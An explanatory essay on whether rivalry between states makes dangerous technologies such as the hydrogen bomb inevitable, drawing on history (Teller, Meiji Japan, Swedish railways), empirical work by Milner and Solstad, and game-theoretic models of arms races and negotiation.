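# Does rivalry between states make dangerous technologies inevitable?

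## What does it mean to say that rivalry makes a technology inevitable?

Governments have often built weapons they feared, commonly arguing that a rival would otherwise build them. Some people who give this reason also say that nobody could have prevented the weapon, because it would have been built whatever any one country chose. That is a claim about history rather than a reason for acting, so it needs different evidence.

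Edward Teller, a Hungarian-born physicist who had worked on the American atomic bomb, made the historical claim early. On 31 October 1945 he wrote to his colleague Enrico Fermi about the hydrogen bomb, a weapon that would draw its energy from fusing hydrogen nuclei and that nobody yet knew how to make. "If the development is possible, it is out of our powers to prevent it," he wrote. He thought Americans could only delay it by some years. According to *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989), a history of the scientists' quarrel over the bomb, a panel of four physicists, including Fermi, had advised Washington a month earlier against developing the weapon. Arthur Compton, another member, explained that they would "prefer defeat in war" to a victory won through the human suffering its use would cause. Teller disagreed sharply. He argued that other nations could find their own way to a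 hydrogen bomb, and that the United States could have one in five years and should.

He goes from "possible" to "out of our powers to prevent" without saying who would build the technology. Whether that step holds depends on who would build it and why.

### Technology with a course of its own

Technological determinism is the view that technology follows its own course and shapes society more than society shapes it. In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Robert Heilbroner (1967) argued that the steam-mill followed the hand-mill because the technical conquest of nature has "one and only one grand avenue of advance". He offered three pieces of evidence, which he acknowledged were only suggestive. Inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time. Advances come in small steps, and nobody experimented with electricity in 1500. Many scientists, he thought, would also venture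 a general forecast of what technology could do in twenty-five or even fifty years. He explained this pattern by the limits on what people in a given period can know and make. A steam engine requires some understanding of how steam behaves, as well as large iron cylinders cast with tolerable accuracy, and James Watt and Matthew Boulton had trouble fitting the piston to the cylinder.

This thesis is about the order in which technologies appear. If it is right, no society gets nuclear power before electricity, but it does not imply that a society with electricity must go on to develop nuclear power. Heilbroner confined the thesis to societies that want to develop such technology, and he expressly excluded military technology. He also conceded that a good deal depends on government support and economic conditions. Interchangeable parts failed to catch on in France and England for lack of government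 interest or market demand, then succeeded in America, mainly because the government backed them and labour was expensive.

The opposing view, called the social shaping of technology, is that interests, institutions and choices decide which technologies people build and in what form. Pittinsky (2019), in *The Social Shaping of Technology (SST)*, traces the phrase to a 1985 collection edited by Donald MacKenzie and Judy Wajcman, who complained that social scientists studied the effects of technology and neglected what had shaped it. The 1999 edition, *The social shaping of technology*, applies the idea to weapons as well as to factories and homes. Historians who look closely at where technologies come from generally take this side, according to the summary of Smith (1994), *Does Technology Drive History?* Military historians may be an exception, since *Technological determinism(s) and the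 study of war* (2019) warns that they can slip into determinism without noticing.

An argument from rivalry combines elements of social shaping and determinism. It grants that people choose every step, out of interest and fear, as the social shapers say, but adds that the outcome may not depend on what any single society chooses, which sounds like determinism. A technology is *de facto determined* if it arrives whatever any one state chooses, even though people still choose to build it. Heilbroner made a similar point about peacetime, writing that under a market system technical change comes to look like an impersonal force because the means of controlling it are still rudimentary. Allan Dafoe's thesis of military-economic adaptationism applies the idea to states, holding that military and economic competition pushes societies onto similar technological paths.

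### Four claims in one word

"Inevitable" can mean that someone will build the technology, that every rival will build it, that it will come by a certain date, or that it will take a certain form. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support another.

The best-known general argument that someone will build a technology is the technological completion conjecture, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). It holds that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will sooner or later acquire "all important basic capabilities" that any possible technology could give them. Bostrom's reason is that even if nobody funds a line of research, general progress in instruments and understanding may open an indirect route, or make the neglected one so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

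Bostrom named two ways in which the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too hard to reach, however long people tried. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even while science in general continued. Successful restraint would be an example of the second, so nobody can use the conjecture to prove that restraint must fail. The conjecture also doesn't depend on rivalry, since a single world government whose scientists kept working would satisfy its condition just as well as two hostile blocs. And it concerns which capabilities people obtain in the long run, not whether they use them. Bostrom added that a capability, once obtained, need not be used.

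The claim that every rival will build the technology is much stronger, and the atomic bomb counts against it. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a paper on inventions that could devastate civilisation, Bostrom notes that only nine states had nuclear weapons seventy-three years after Hiroshima. He attributes this partly to treaties and anti-proliferation efforts.

Claims of inevitability are even looser about dates. In March 1947 Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, told the government's atomic advisers that the question of the hydrogen bomb could be fully analysed sometime between 1952 and 1967. A range of fifteen years leaves governments a lot to decide. Teller concedes this in his letter when he writes "some years". Bostrom argues that even if every possible technology were certain to come, the timing and order would still matter, since a defence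 is worth more if it comes before the weapon it defends against. He also answers scientists who say that somebody else will do the work anyway. If their efforts make no difference to when the discovery comes, he argues, they are wasting their time and should stop for that reason. If their efforts do make a difference, even a month might matter, for instance where a weapon carries a serious risk every month until defences are ready.

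The claim that a technology must take a particular form is the one people most often assume and least often argue for. One of Heilbroner's footnotes quotes a count of twenty-one basically different means of flying and four ways to make uranium explosive. He rightly offered this as a sign that inventions cluster. It also suggests that a society may be bound to fly without being bound to build any particular aircraft. The hydrogen bomb could also have taken different forms. In the late 1940s Los Alamos was studying both the Super, a bomb of nearly unlimited power, and a "booster", an ordinary atomic bomb with a little heavy hydrogen at its core to strengthen the blast. Someone who called "the hydrogen bomb" inevitable in 1945 would not have specified which of these, or what else, would be built.

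### "If we don't, they will"

Officials facing a decision seldom appeal to the long run. They have a particular rival in mind, and their argument, written out, has four premises:

1. The rival can build it.
2. The rival will build it even if we hold back.
3. Going without is worse than both having it.
4. No agreement to hold back can be checked.

The conclusion is that we should build it.

Teller's point that other nations could develop the bomb on their own supports only the premise that the rival can build it. Even that premise is incomplete without an estimate of how soon, because a state whose rival is twenty years from success has time to wait and watch.

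The premise that the rival will build even if we hold back is easy to confuse with a weaker one, that the rival will build if we do. If a rival starts a programme in response to ours, that shows how it reacts when we build, but it is little evidence of what it would have done if we had held back. Establishing the stronger premise requires evidence about something that did not happen, which is why historians can argue over it for decades.

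In the list above, "going without" means going without while the rival has the weapon. Compton's letter rejects the premise that this is the worse outcome, since he would accept defeat. The same disagreement came back in 1949, after the first Soviet atomic test. Galison and Bernstein report that Oppenheimer and the chemist James Conant opposed building the Super even if the Soviets built it. Fermi called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" but reluctantly concluded that America had to develop it if the Soviets did. All three wanted a world without the weapon, but they disagreed about what to do if only the other side had it. The premise doesn't cover how either outcome compares with nobody having the weapon, so a government can accept the premise and still like that third outcome best.

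Even if a rival would build the technology when the other state held back alone, the argument still needs the premise about checking an agreement. A state that would exploit a rival's one-sided restraint might still keep an agreement that bound both, provided that each could see the other keeping it.

Even if all four premises are true, they only show what one government should do, and governments do not always do what they should. They also leave open what it should build, since a state may be able to protect itself with something short of the finished weapon. Norris Bradbury, who took over Los Alamos in 1945, tried to separate studying a weapon from building it. He told his staff that October that the laboratory had to find out whether a Super was feasible, but that this did not mean it would build one. In the same talk he admitted that "feasible" was a weasel word, because only building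 a thing finally settles whether it can be built.

Several more conditions must hold to get from "we should build it" to "it will come whatever any one state chooses". The same four premises must be true for the rival, or the rival must want the weapon for reasons of its own. Leaders on both sides must believe the premises, act on them, and have the money and skilled people to build the weapon. Domestic opponents, such as a legislature or a group of scientists who refuse to work on the project, must be unable to stop them. The weapon must also be physically possible, which was not known of the hydrogen bomb in 1945. Any of these conditions can fail even if the original argument is sound. If they all hold, the weapon will arrive, but its date and form remain open.

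### Independent builders and mutual expectation

A rival may build a technology for reasons that have nothing to do with rivalry. An *independent builder* would build it whatever its rivals did, perhaps to frighten a weaker neighbour or because its scientists had persuaded the leadership that the work was worth doing for its own sake. Rivalry is the cause under *mutual expectation*, where each state builds only because it expects the other to.

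Two governments might both reason as Fermi did in 1949. Each would think the weapon evil and gladly leave it alone, but would build it if the other did. Since neither could see into the other's laboratories, both would build. Each would later discover that the other had been building too, and conclude that it had been right. An observer who counted the bombs afterwards could not tell whether the governments had wanted the weapon from the start or had built it only because each feared the other would.

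Without a rival, the independent builder would still build the weapon, but the two reluctant governments would have no reason to begin. Rivalry therefore produces the weapon only in their case. Trust could remove their motive, which is entirely a belief about the other side. Bostrom makes a related point about the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe and provoke a response. He remarks that a technology that rewarded whoever struck first would be far less alarming between states that felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. Such trust would not stop a state that wanted the weapon anyway, though a change in its own aims or outside pressure might.

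Expectations can also be wrong. Bostrom imagines that the Manhattan Project's leaders had found a 1 per cent chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and needed ten more years of study to settle the matter. He suggests they would presumably have wanted everyone to wait, but might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would not wait. A footnote cites an account by Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, suggesting that the thought of a runaway chain reaction may have dampened Hitler's enthusiasm for the bomb. If so, the Americans in this scenario would have taken the risk to beat a rival who was put off by the same danger.

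This affects what "de facto determined" can cover. Suppose there is one independent builder, and every other state would build only in response. The others can truthfully say that their restraint would not have prevented the weapon, but the independent builder cannot, because its own choice decides whether the weapon is built. The weapon will arrive whatever any one state chooses only if there are at least two independent builders, or if two states each expect the other to build so firmly that neither can change that expectation by holding back alone. With two independent builders, even complete trust between them would not prevent the weapon. With mutual expectation, neither government can prevent it alone, but the two could prevent it together if each had a way to show the other that it was holding back.

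## How could competition between states override a society's choice?

In his thesis of military-economic adaptationism, the political scientist Allan Dafoe argues that competition narrows the choices of every society, not just those of two governments that fear each other. This includes societies that would rather stay as they are.

### Free up close, constrained from a distance

Dafoe thinks scholars mostly use "technological determinism" as a term of dismissal, and he wants to recover the related claims behind it. Some stress that technology develops outside anyone's control, others that it shapes the society that uses it. Either kind can be true without the other. A parliament might freely choose to build railways and then find that they had changed the country's towns and trade. Or every government might feel obliged to build a weapon that none ever used, and daily life might go on much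 as before. The argument that rivalry makes dangerous technologies inevitable needs only the claim about control.

Dafoe also thinks that determinists and social shapers can both be right, at different scales. A historian reading one cabinet's minutes finds ministers arguing and can easily imagine the vote going the other way, while one comparing fifty countries over a century finds that most of them ended up with steam power and railways. Both can be right if refusing a technology is possible but hard to keep up. If several countries turn down the railway in any given decade, but then lose wars, imitate their neighbours or are frightened by fighting nearby, few will still be refusing fifty years later.

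However, countries look alike from a distance partly because the descriptions are coarse. Broad comparisons are good evidence that a technology arrived, but poor evidence about the form it took. For example, "has a railway" is true both of a country with one line to a port and of a country with a dense national network.

### Selection, copying and anticipation

One way competition could override a society's choice is through selection, which works on states roughly as bankruptcy works on firms. States that fall behind lose wars, territory or wealth, and those that keep up survive, whether or not anybody planned it. *Reckless States and Realism* (2009) describes how Kenneth Waltz, a theorist of international politics, relied on selection because he disliked assuming that states are rational. In his account, states often behave unstrategically, but those that follow "accepted and successful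 practices" more often rise to the top, and the rest "fall by the wayside".

Copying is quicker, since a government can learn from another state's defeat. But it needs a visible success to copy, and the money and organisation to do so. A government that can't raise taxes or recruits may see what works and still be unable to adopt it.

Anticipation means that leaders act because they expect defeat or decline, before either happens. *Technological Change and the International System* (Milner and Solstad, 2021) quotes Joseph Stalin, who said in 1931 that the Soviet Union was 50 or 100 years behind the advanced countries and had to catch up in ten: "Either we do it, or we shall go under."

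Only anticipation can start work on a weapon that doesn't yet exist, because selection and copying both require that somebody already has the technology. In 1945 there was no hydrogen bomb to copy, and no state had lost a war because it lacked one.

### Japan after 1853

In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry brought four American warships, two of them steamers, into the bay below Edo, now Tokyo, and demanded that Japan open its ports. The Tokugawa shoguns, Japan's military rulers, had kept most foreigners out for more than two centuries. Twenty years later Japan had a railway, a conscript army and a government committed to Western industry.

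Japan began responding to the threat of Western attack before Perry came, though no Western power had yet made war on it. In 1842, after news of Britain's victory over China in the Opium War, the shogunate relaxed a standing order to fire on foreign ships. Around 1850 the domain of Saga, which helped guard the port of Nagasaki, used a Dutch manual to build a furnace for casting iron cannon.

Japan then copied Western militaries on a large scale. The shogunate brought in Dutch officers to teach at a naval school in 1855. The government that replaced it modelled its navy on Britain's and its army on France's, then turned to German advisers for the army in the 1880s, after Prussia had beaten France. By then, Japanese leaders had little doubt that they needed a modern army, but they could still decide what kind.

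In Japan, selection acted more on rival groups within the country than on the country as a whole. Many samurai in the domains of Satsuma and Chōshū wanted to expel the foreigners. British ships bombarded Satsuma's capital in 1863, and a fleet from four Western countries destroyed Chōshū's shore batteries the next year. Leaders of both domains then bought Western ships and rifles, and in 1868 they overthrew the shogunate. This is one of the clearest historical cases of competition changing the minds of people who had wanted to expel foreigners. It is weaker evidence that the side with older technology loses, because the shogunate was also buying Western arms and had French instructors.

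Korea modernised later than Japan, which annexed it in 1910. *The Return of Conquest?* (Fazal, 2022) uses Korea to illustrate the danger of lying between rivals, so Korea's fall is not clear evidence that competition eliminates states that modernise late. China is also a difficult case for that thesis. It had already lost two wars to Western powers when its government bought the country's first railway in 1877 and tore it up. Chinese officials kept refusing railways for years, under pressure at least as heavy as Japan faced, and China survived as a state, though it suffered greatly.

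### Does technology spread faster when power is spread out?

Japan's case may be famous because the country adopted so much technology, and it may not be typical. Helen Milner, a political scientist, and Sondre Ulvund Solstad, a data journalist, looked for a pattern across nearly 160 countries between 1820 and 2008. They reasoned that technology should spread faster when many states are close in strength than when a few dominate, because leaders have more to fear when states are closely matched.

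Milner and Solstad first set this out as a model. A government chooses a level of support for a new technology, *s*, between 0 and 1, where low values mean blocking it. Firms with a stake in the old methods reward the government for holding back, and consumers reward it for going ahead. With probability *p* the country then falls into a dispute with another state, whose strength is a random draw from a range running from −γ to γ. If the two are close in strength, both escalate; if they are far apart, the weaker backs down and bears the loss. The competitiveness of the system is *p*/γ, which rises when disputes become likelier or when strengths bunch together. The government ends up choosing the *s* that maximises

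3V(s) + g_f(s) + g_c(s)

Here V is the expected result of a dispute, and g_f and g_c are what firms and consumers gain or lose from the technology itself. V counts three times because the government, the firms and the consumers all suffer if the country loses. As *p*/γ rises, each extra step of adoption increases V more, so *s* goes up. Even firms that would lose money from the technology then have less reason to oppose it.

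In the model, competition between states can push a society's choice against domestic opposition, but it doesn't fully override that opposition. As long as both groups offer rewards, the chosen *s* lies strictly between 0 and 1, so competition influences the choice without settling it. The model also fixes the rival state's strength in advance. The rival never speeds up in response to this country, so the model leaves out how each state's expectations about the other affect its choices.

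For the test, Milner and Solstad tracked the yearly growth in units per person of twenty technologies, listed in their *Online Appendix*. The list includes telegrams, railways, ships, tractors, computers and cash machines, but no weapons. They dropped each technology once its use began to fall in the leading country, so that sending fewer telegrams after the telephone arrived did not count as technological backwardness. Their data contained more than 90,000 observations.

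They measured power by each state's share of six resources: total population, urban population, military spending, military personnel, iron and steel output, and energy use. Their index of concentration is

√[(Σπᵢ² − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)]

where πᵢ is the share held by state *i* and *n* is the number of states. It would be 0 if all states were equal and 1 if one state held everything. Over the whole period it moved between 0.22 and 0.42.

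A one-standard-deviation fall in the index, from 0.28 to 0.24, went with a rise of nearly a third in the average growth of technology use, from 4.26 to 5.6 per cent a year. Milner and Solstad found no comparable effect for war, civil war or a change of regime. When they left out televisions and cash machines, which they thought least likely to help in a conflict, the link grew about 20 per cent stronger, as we would expect if worries about security are behind it.

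The evidence is weaker than it looks from the number of observations. Concentration has the same value for every country in a given year, so there are only 188 yearly values, and they change slowly. Milner and Solstad repeated the test on 188 worldwide averages and found that concentration alone accounted for about 40 per cent of the variation. The estimated effect fell by almost half when they allowed for worldwide military spending.

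They also tested the timing with a method known as Granger causality. The analyst predicts this year's adoption from adoption in earlier years, then adds earlier figures for concentration and checks whether the prediction improves. Adding concentration improved the prediction, whether they looked back one year or as many as four. Earlier adoption did not improve predictions of concentration. This makes it harder to argue that the causation ran the other way, with new technology redistributing power.

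A third factor could still move concentration of power first and adoption of technology later. A world war, for example, leaves the victors with an unusual share of the world's power and much of the world too poor to buy cars. Milner and Solstad checked for this by marking the five years after each world war, and the link held, but other such factors could remain. They detected no reverse effect over a few years, but one could exist over decades, and they accept that concentration and adoption probably influence each other in the long run. Drezner (2019), in *Technological change and international relations*, also argues that influence runs both ways. The link could also reflect overlap between the measures, since the power index includes steel and energy while the technologies include steel and electricity. Milner and Solstad answered this concern well by rebuilding the index without steel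 and energy, which made the link slightly stronger.

Sweden's railways are an example of how fear of war can change a government's decision. The Riksdag, the Swedish parliament, had refused for more than 25 years to spend state money on railways. Large landowners feared that industry would weaken their position, and some opponents warned that trains would spread cholera. Soon after the Crimean War broke out in October 1853, the Riksdag agreed to build railways. Johan August Gripenstedt, later the finance minister, compared them to fortifications. It was already well known that trains could carry troops, but the war gave Swedish leaders a reason to care.

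The case is a strong example of a state acting in anticipation, since nobody was attacking Sweden, but it is weaker support for the index. Concentration had fallen by only a third of a standard deviation since 1845, which by Milner and Solstad's estimate would speed adoption by less than half a percentage point a year. News of a great-power war more likely caused such a sharp reversal.

### If conquest is rare

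Competition can select against states that refuse a technology only if some states disappear, and before 1945 many did. By Fazal's count, a state disappeared every three years on average between 1816 and 1945, and about a quarter of all states were eliminated by force at some point. Since the world had roughly a third as many states as now, each state's risk was about one in two hundred a year. A government might well worry about that risk, but it would weed out countries that refuse a particular technology only slowly.

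Competition between states also selected poorly for strength. Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, found that states caught between two rivals were significantly more likely to die, while the relationship between power and survival was "tenuous". About half of the states that died violently since 1816 later came back. *Myths of military revolution* disputes the familiar story that, in the centuries before then, military competition gave Europeans the weapons, tactics and states with which they conquered other continents. The features that supposedly made European armies superior were missing from European expeditions to Asia, Africa and the Americas.

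Since 1945, states have almost stopped conquering other states outright. North Vietnam absorbed South Vietnam in 1975, but when Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990, an American-led coalition drove it out. Fazal attributes the decline to a norm against conquest, which the United States had strategic reasons to enforce, and to nuclear weapons, growing trade and the memory of the Second World War. A state that turns down a new technology today is therefore unlikely to be conquered as a result.

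A state that falls behind its rivals may still lose a good deal. In *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, Altman (2020) found that attempts to take parts of states remained far more common than earlier scholars had recognised. His later book covers 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024. According to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), a notice of the book, challengers now tend to seize a small region and then try to avoid a war. Great powers have also replaced foreign governments without moving borders, as the Soviet Union did in Hungary in 1956, and a leader may fear that as much as annexation. The norm against conquest is also not secure. Russia tried to take the whole of Ukraine in 2022, and RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) describes the norm as "now crumbling".

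A better reply on behalf of Dafoe's thesis is that conquest may be rare because threatened states kept up with their rivals. If every country in danger acquires enough weapons to deter an attack, there will be few conquests, however strong the pressure. This may well be part of the truth, but it means that the pressure comes mainly from countries expecting conquest, which mostly does not happen.

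The pressure depends on how governments see one another, and their expectations about rivals have often been wrong. Those expectations can also change while the facts stay the same, as they did in Stockholm. The pressure can still be strong because, as Milner and Solstad point out, *p* in the model can stand for the likelihood of a challenge multiplied by its severity. Even an improbable disaster can therefore outweigh a lot of lobbying at home.

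### Adopting a technology and inventing one

Nearly all of this evidence concerns useful things that already existed. A Satsuma official in 1864 had seen British steam warships shell his city, so he knew that Britain could build them and would go on building them even if Japan held back. When an official is considering a weapon that nobody has made, the premises that a rival can build it and will do so even if we hold back are both forecasts.

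Milner and Solstad distinguish adoption from invention. They found no link between the concentration of power and the pace of invention for their twenty technologies, though twenty inventions in two centuries is a small sample. They also warn that their theory may fit less well where a technology is closely tied to crucial military systems, such as missile guidance. They describe the Cold War as a period when power was very concentrated, and so relatively uncompetitive by their measure, in which the superpowers cooperated to keep nuclear technology from others. Yet the superpowers also built the hydrogen bomb against each other, so this measure is a poor guide to when states will invent dangerous weapons.

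The work of the political scientist Mark Zachary Taylor, which Milner and Solstad discuss, better supports extending the thesis to invention. Taylor argues that governments back innovation when threats from abroad outweigh the trouble of upsetting interests at home, a condition he calls "creative insecurity". Invention also becomes a matter of adoption once one state succeeds, because every other state then faces a rival that already has the weapon. Even so, most states have not acquired nuclear weapons.

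The effect of rivalry also depends on how useful a technology is without it. Railways cut Swedish freight rates by more than half, so merchants had reason to want them with or without a Russian threat, and rivalry mainly brought them sooner. A weapon may have no use except against a rival, so fear of that rival could influence its adoption more than the adoption of tractors or telephones.

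## When is "if we don't, they will" a sound reason to build?

A government that builds a weapon out of fear of its rival may give the rival the same reason to build. The political scientist John Herz named this the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950) and traced it to groups living side by side with no authority above them. In his account, the dilemma can arise even if no group wants anything that belongs to another.

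Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) illustrates the problem with navies. Britain needed a strong fleet to keep its shipping lanes open, but that fleet could also raid any coast and cut off any colony. Before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain closer to Berlin. Jervis thinks Grey was half right, because Germany did build its navy against Britain, but the British often overlooked that they could seize German colonies and trade in any quarrel.

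Jervis also quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 whose reasoning comes close to "if we don't, they will." It concerned a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build a line too. If both countries built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off. If only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off. The memorandum therefore recommended building. As Jervis points out, its author never considered that neither side might build. The passage also gives no estimate of how likely Russia was to build if Britain held back.

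### Two games that differ by one number

Suppose two states must each decide whether to build a weapon without seeing the other's choice. The numbers below represent how much a state likes each outcome.

| | Rival abstains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| State abstains | 3 | 0 |
| State builds | 4 or 2 | 1 |

If building alone is worth 4, the two states face a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever its rival does, each state does better by building. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival abstains, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival builds. So both build and get 1, although each would have got 3 if both had abstained.

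If building alone is worth only 2, the best choice depends on the rival. Let *q* be the chance that the rival abstains. Then

- abstaining is worth 3*q* + 0(1 − *q*) = 3*q*
- building is worth 2*q* + 1(1 − *q*) = 1 + *q*

Abstaining is better when 3*q* > 1 + *q*, that is, when *q* is above one half. This game is called the stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag if they work together, but any of them may run off after a rabbit for fear that another will.

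"If we don't, they will" is a real reason to build only in the stag hunt, where each state builds because it expects the other to. In the prisoner's dilemma, a state would build even if it were certain that its rival would not, so the rival's plans are not its reason for building. A government that sincerely offers the argument therefore implies that it does not want to be the only one with the weapon.

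It is hard to check whether that is true, because a government that wants to be ahead has good reason to say it only wants to keep up. In *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (1985), the psychologist Plous tried to check it for the nuclear arms race by surveying US senators and people standing in for the Soviet political elite. Their answers fitted what Plous called a perceptual dilemma, in which each side most prefers mutual disarmament but believes the other would most like to be the only one armed. In the numbers above, each state values building alone at 2 but thinks its rival values it at 4. Each therefore takes its rival for an independent builder, and builds too. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the senators may have given the respectable answer and the stand-ins were not Soviet leaders.

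The decision also depends on how bad it would be to abstain alone and fall behind. If falling behind would be a catastrophe worth −3 instead of 0, a state in the stag hunt should abstain only if it is more than 80 per cent sure that its rival will too. If falling behind were worth 0.5, the state would need to be only a little over one-third sure. Jervis interprets the American dispute over the hydrogen bomb as a disagreement about this payoff. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States could safely let the Soviet Union lead for a while, while its advocates thought a Soviet lead made catastrophe "all but certain".

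A state that can survive being behind can also hold back openly and see what the rival does. If the rival answers in kind, building first is worth 1, because the rival will build too, while abstaining first is worth 3*q*, where *q* is now the chance that the rival is willing to abstain. Abstaining is better once *q* passes one third, so going first takes less trust than choosing blind. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024) work out the general case in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, allowing for a rival that mistakes restraint for building. In this example, holding back first loses its advantage if the rival makes that mistake more than a third of the time, which is a serious limit for weapons that states develop in secret.

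Acemoglu and Wolitzky also show that when states choose without seeing each other's decisions, both will abstain only if each trusts the other. Suppose everyone knows that state A would abstain if state B did, but A thinks B is less than 50% likely to be willing to do the same. A will then build, and B will build too because it expects this, even though it knows A is willing to abstain if B does.

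### Adding the danger of the technology

So far the only harm a weapon does is to the side without it. Many feared technologies also threaten their makers, for example through accidents or theft. Suppose that each builder imposes an expected loss of *c* on both states, and that building alone is otherwise worth 4. The values become

- both abstain: 3
- the state builds alone: 4 − *c*
- the state abstains alone: −*c*
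- both build: 1 − 2*c*

If the rival abstains, the state gets 4 − *c* by building and 3 by abstaining. If the rival builds, the state gets 1 − 2*c* by building and −*c* by abstaining. In both cases, building changes its payoff by 1 − *c*. When *c* is greater than 1, the state should therefore abstain whatever the rival does, even if the game began as a prisoner's dilemma. The premise that going without the weapon while the rival has it is worse than both having it is true in this example exactly when *c* is below 1, so the soundness of the argument depends on how dangerous the technology is.

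In practice, the choice depends on how dangerous each government thinks the technology is, and they may disagree. Suppose one thinks *c* is 0.5 and the other thinks it is 2. The less worried government builds and the more worried one abstains. If the worried government is right, it ends up with −2, which is better than the −3 it would have got by building as well. It would do far better to convince its rival of the danger, since both would then abstain and get 3.

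This result assumes that a second builder adds as much danger as the first, which is not always true. If the harm comes from the mere existence of the weapon, perhaps because its design is bound to leak, the loss of *c* occurs once, however many states build. A state whose rival is building then gets 1 − *c* if it builds and −*c* if it abstains, so it should build however large *c* is. If the rival is abstaining and *c* is above 1, the state should abstain too. The game is then a stag hunt instead of a prisoner's dilemma, and abstaining is better when *q*, the chance that the rival will abstain, is greater than 1/*c*. If *c* is 2, the state needs better than even odds that its rival will abstain, and if *c* is 10, it needs better than a one-in-ten chance.

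The harm might also come only if both states build, for instance because an arms race makes war more likely. Jervis notes that if both see mutual building as the worst outcome, but each would still like to build alone, they are playing Chicken. If a state is sure that its rival will build whatever it does, that is then a reason to hold back. Each government therefore has an incentive to convince the other that nothing will stop it from building.

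### Choosing more than once

States that expect to deal with each other for a long time can sustain restraint even in the prisoner's dilemma. Leave the danger aside, and suppose that two states play the first game every year. Each abstains as long as the other has always done so, and builds for ever after if the other breaks ranks. Each values next year at a fraction δ of this year, the year after at δ², and so on. A state that cheats gains 1 this year, because it gets 4 instead of 3. In every later year it loses 2, because it gets 1 instead of 3. Cheating does not pay if

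1 ≤ 2(δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = 2δ/(1 − δ)

which holds when δ is at least one third. Most governments care more than that about next year. But restraint is only one possible outcome. If each side expects the other to build every year, both will, however patient they are.

The calculation also assumes that the rival discovers the cheating within a year and catches up at once. If the cheater stays ahead for *n* years, it gains 1 a year before the losses begin, and restraint requires δⁿ to be at least one third. This means δ must be at least about 0.80 for a five-year lead and about 0.90 for a ten-year lead. The arithmetic is the same whether the rival is slow to detect the cheating or slow to catch up. If the lead is permanent, the cheater gets 4 every year instead of 3, and cheating is the better choice however patient the state is. A weapon that allowed its first owner to stop everyone else from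 building one would have this effect, so arguments for building rely heavily on claims that a technology gives a lasting advantage to whoever gets it first.

Jervis suggests dividing one large bargain into many small ones, so each side can see whether the other has kept its part before risking more. He also thinks inspection can help states that are ready to cooperate if others do, though even perfect inspection can't guarantee that a rival's aims won't change.

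Mistakes about what a rival has done can undo restraint over time, especially when states can't tell that they have been misread. Acemoglu and Wolitzky model states that meet repeatedly, care only about the present round and learn about each other as they go. If a state holds back and can see that its rival has misread this as building, it knows that the rival's next hostile move may be only a response to the error. Two states that both want peace then eventually learn this about each other and settle into peace. If neither can tell when the other has misread it, a single error can lead to permanent conflict.

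### How a small suspicion spreads

*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows that in the stag hunt, a state that is 99 per cent sure its rival wants peace may still have a reason to build, because the rival may also be unsure whether the state wants peace.

In their model each state pays a cost *k* if it builds, which may be political or moral as well as financial, and only the state itself knows how large its cost is. A state that falls behind loses *d*, and a state that gets ahead gains a small amount *m*. If neither builds, both get 0. A state that thinks its rival will build with probability *p* should build when

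*k* ≤ (1 − *p*)*m* + *pd*

States whose cost of building is below *m* will build regardless of what they expect their rival to do, so they are independent builders. Baliga and Sjöström assume that even the most reluctant state would rather build than fall behind.

If, for example, falling behind costs 10, getting ahead is worth 0.05, and the costs of building are spread evenly between 0 and 5, only one state in a hundred is an independent builder. But a state that allows for a 1 per cent chance of facing one should build if its own cost is below about 0.15, which is true of 3 per cent of states. Its rival can work this out and must allow for a 3 per cent chance, so 7 per cent of states should build. Repeating this reasoning raises the share to 15, 31, 62 and finally 100 per cent. Both states then build for certain, although in about 98 per cent of cases neither is an independent builder and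 both would have preferred that nobody build.

To keep spreading, the suspicion needs a steady supply of states only a little more reluctant than the last ones to give in. In general, it reaches every state if, for every possible cost *k*, the chance that a state's cost is below *k*, multiplied by *d*, is at least *k*. Suppose instead that 1 per cent of states have costs near zero and the rest have costs between 4 and 5. The suspicion stops at the first step, because a 1 per cent chance of falling behind does not justify accepting a cost of 4. About 40 per cent of states would have to build independently before the others joined in. The suspicion also cannot spread this way if one side's costs are public knowledge.

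Real cabinets do not reason through six rounds of percentages, and they don't know how reluctance is distributed among their rivals. The certainty of a race also depends heavily on the assumption about falling behind. If some governments shared Arthur Compton's view that defeat was better than using such a weapon, a race might still be likely, but it would not be certain.

### What talking changes

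Talk looks useless here because every state, whatever it plans to do itself, wants its rival to abstain. Every state would therefore seem to have the same reason to sound peaceful. Baliga and Sjöström confirm that a race would still be certain under the obvious arrangement, in which states eager to build call themselves hawks and reluctant ones call themselves doves.

Talk can prevent a race if states with middling costs announce that they are hawks, while the most reluctant and the most eager states both announce that they are doves. Two hawks then abstain, a hawk and a dove both build, and two doves abstain unless one of them is lying. The middling states call themselves hawks because they care most about matching the rival, and after that announcement they know what it will do. The eager states pose as doves so that they can arm against a rival that trusts them. Once the middling states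 have identified themselves, nearly all the remaining doves are reluctant, and a gap in costs separates them from the few eager impostors. That gap stops suspicion from spreading, much as it did in the example where most costs lay between 4 and 5. If independent builders are rare enough, talk cuts the chance of a race from 100% to almost zero.

Some states are harmed by trusting a rival. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of the naval agreement of 1935, which limited the German fleet to 35 per cent of the British. The British knew they could not easily judge Hitler's strength and thought trusting him was worth the risk, but he signed treaties he did not intend to keep. However, Baliga and Sjöström suggest that both sides may have been sincere about the nuclear test ban treaty of 1963.

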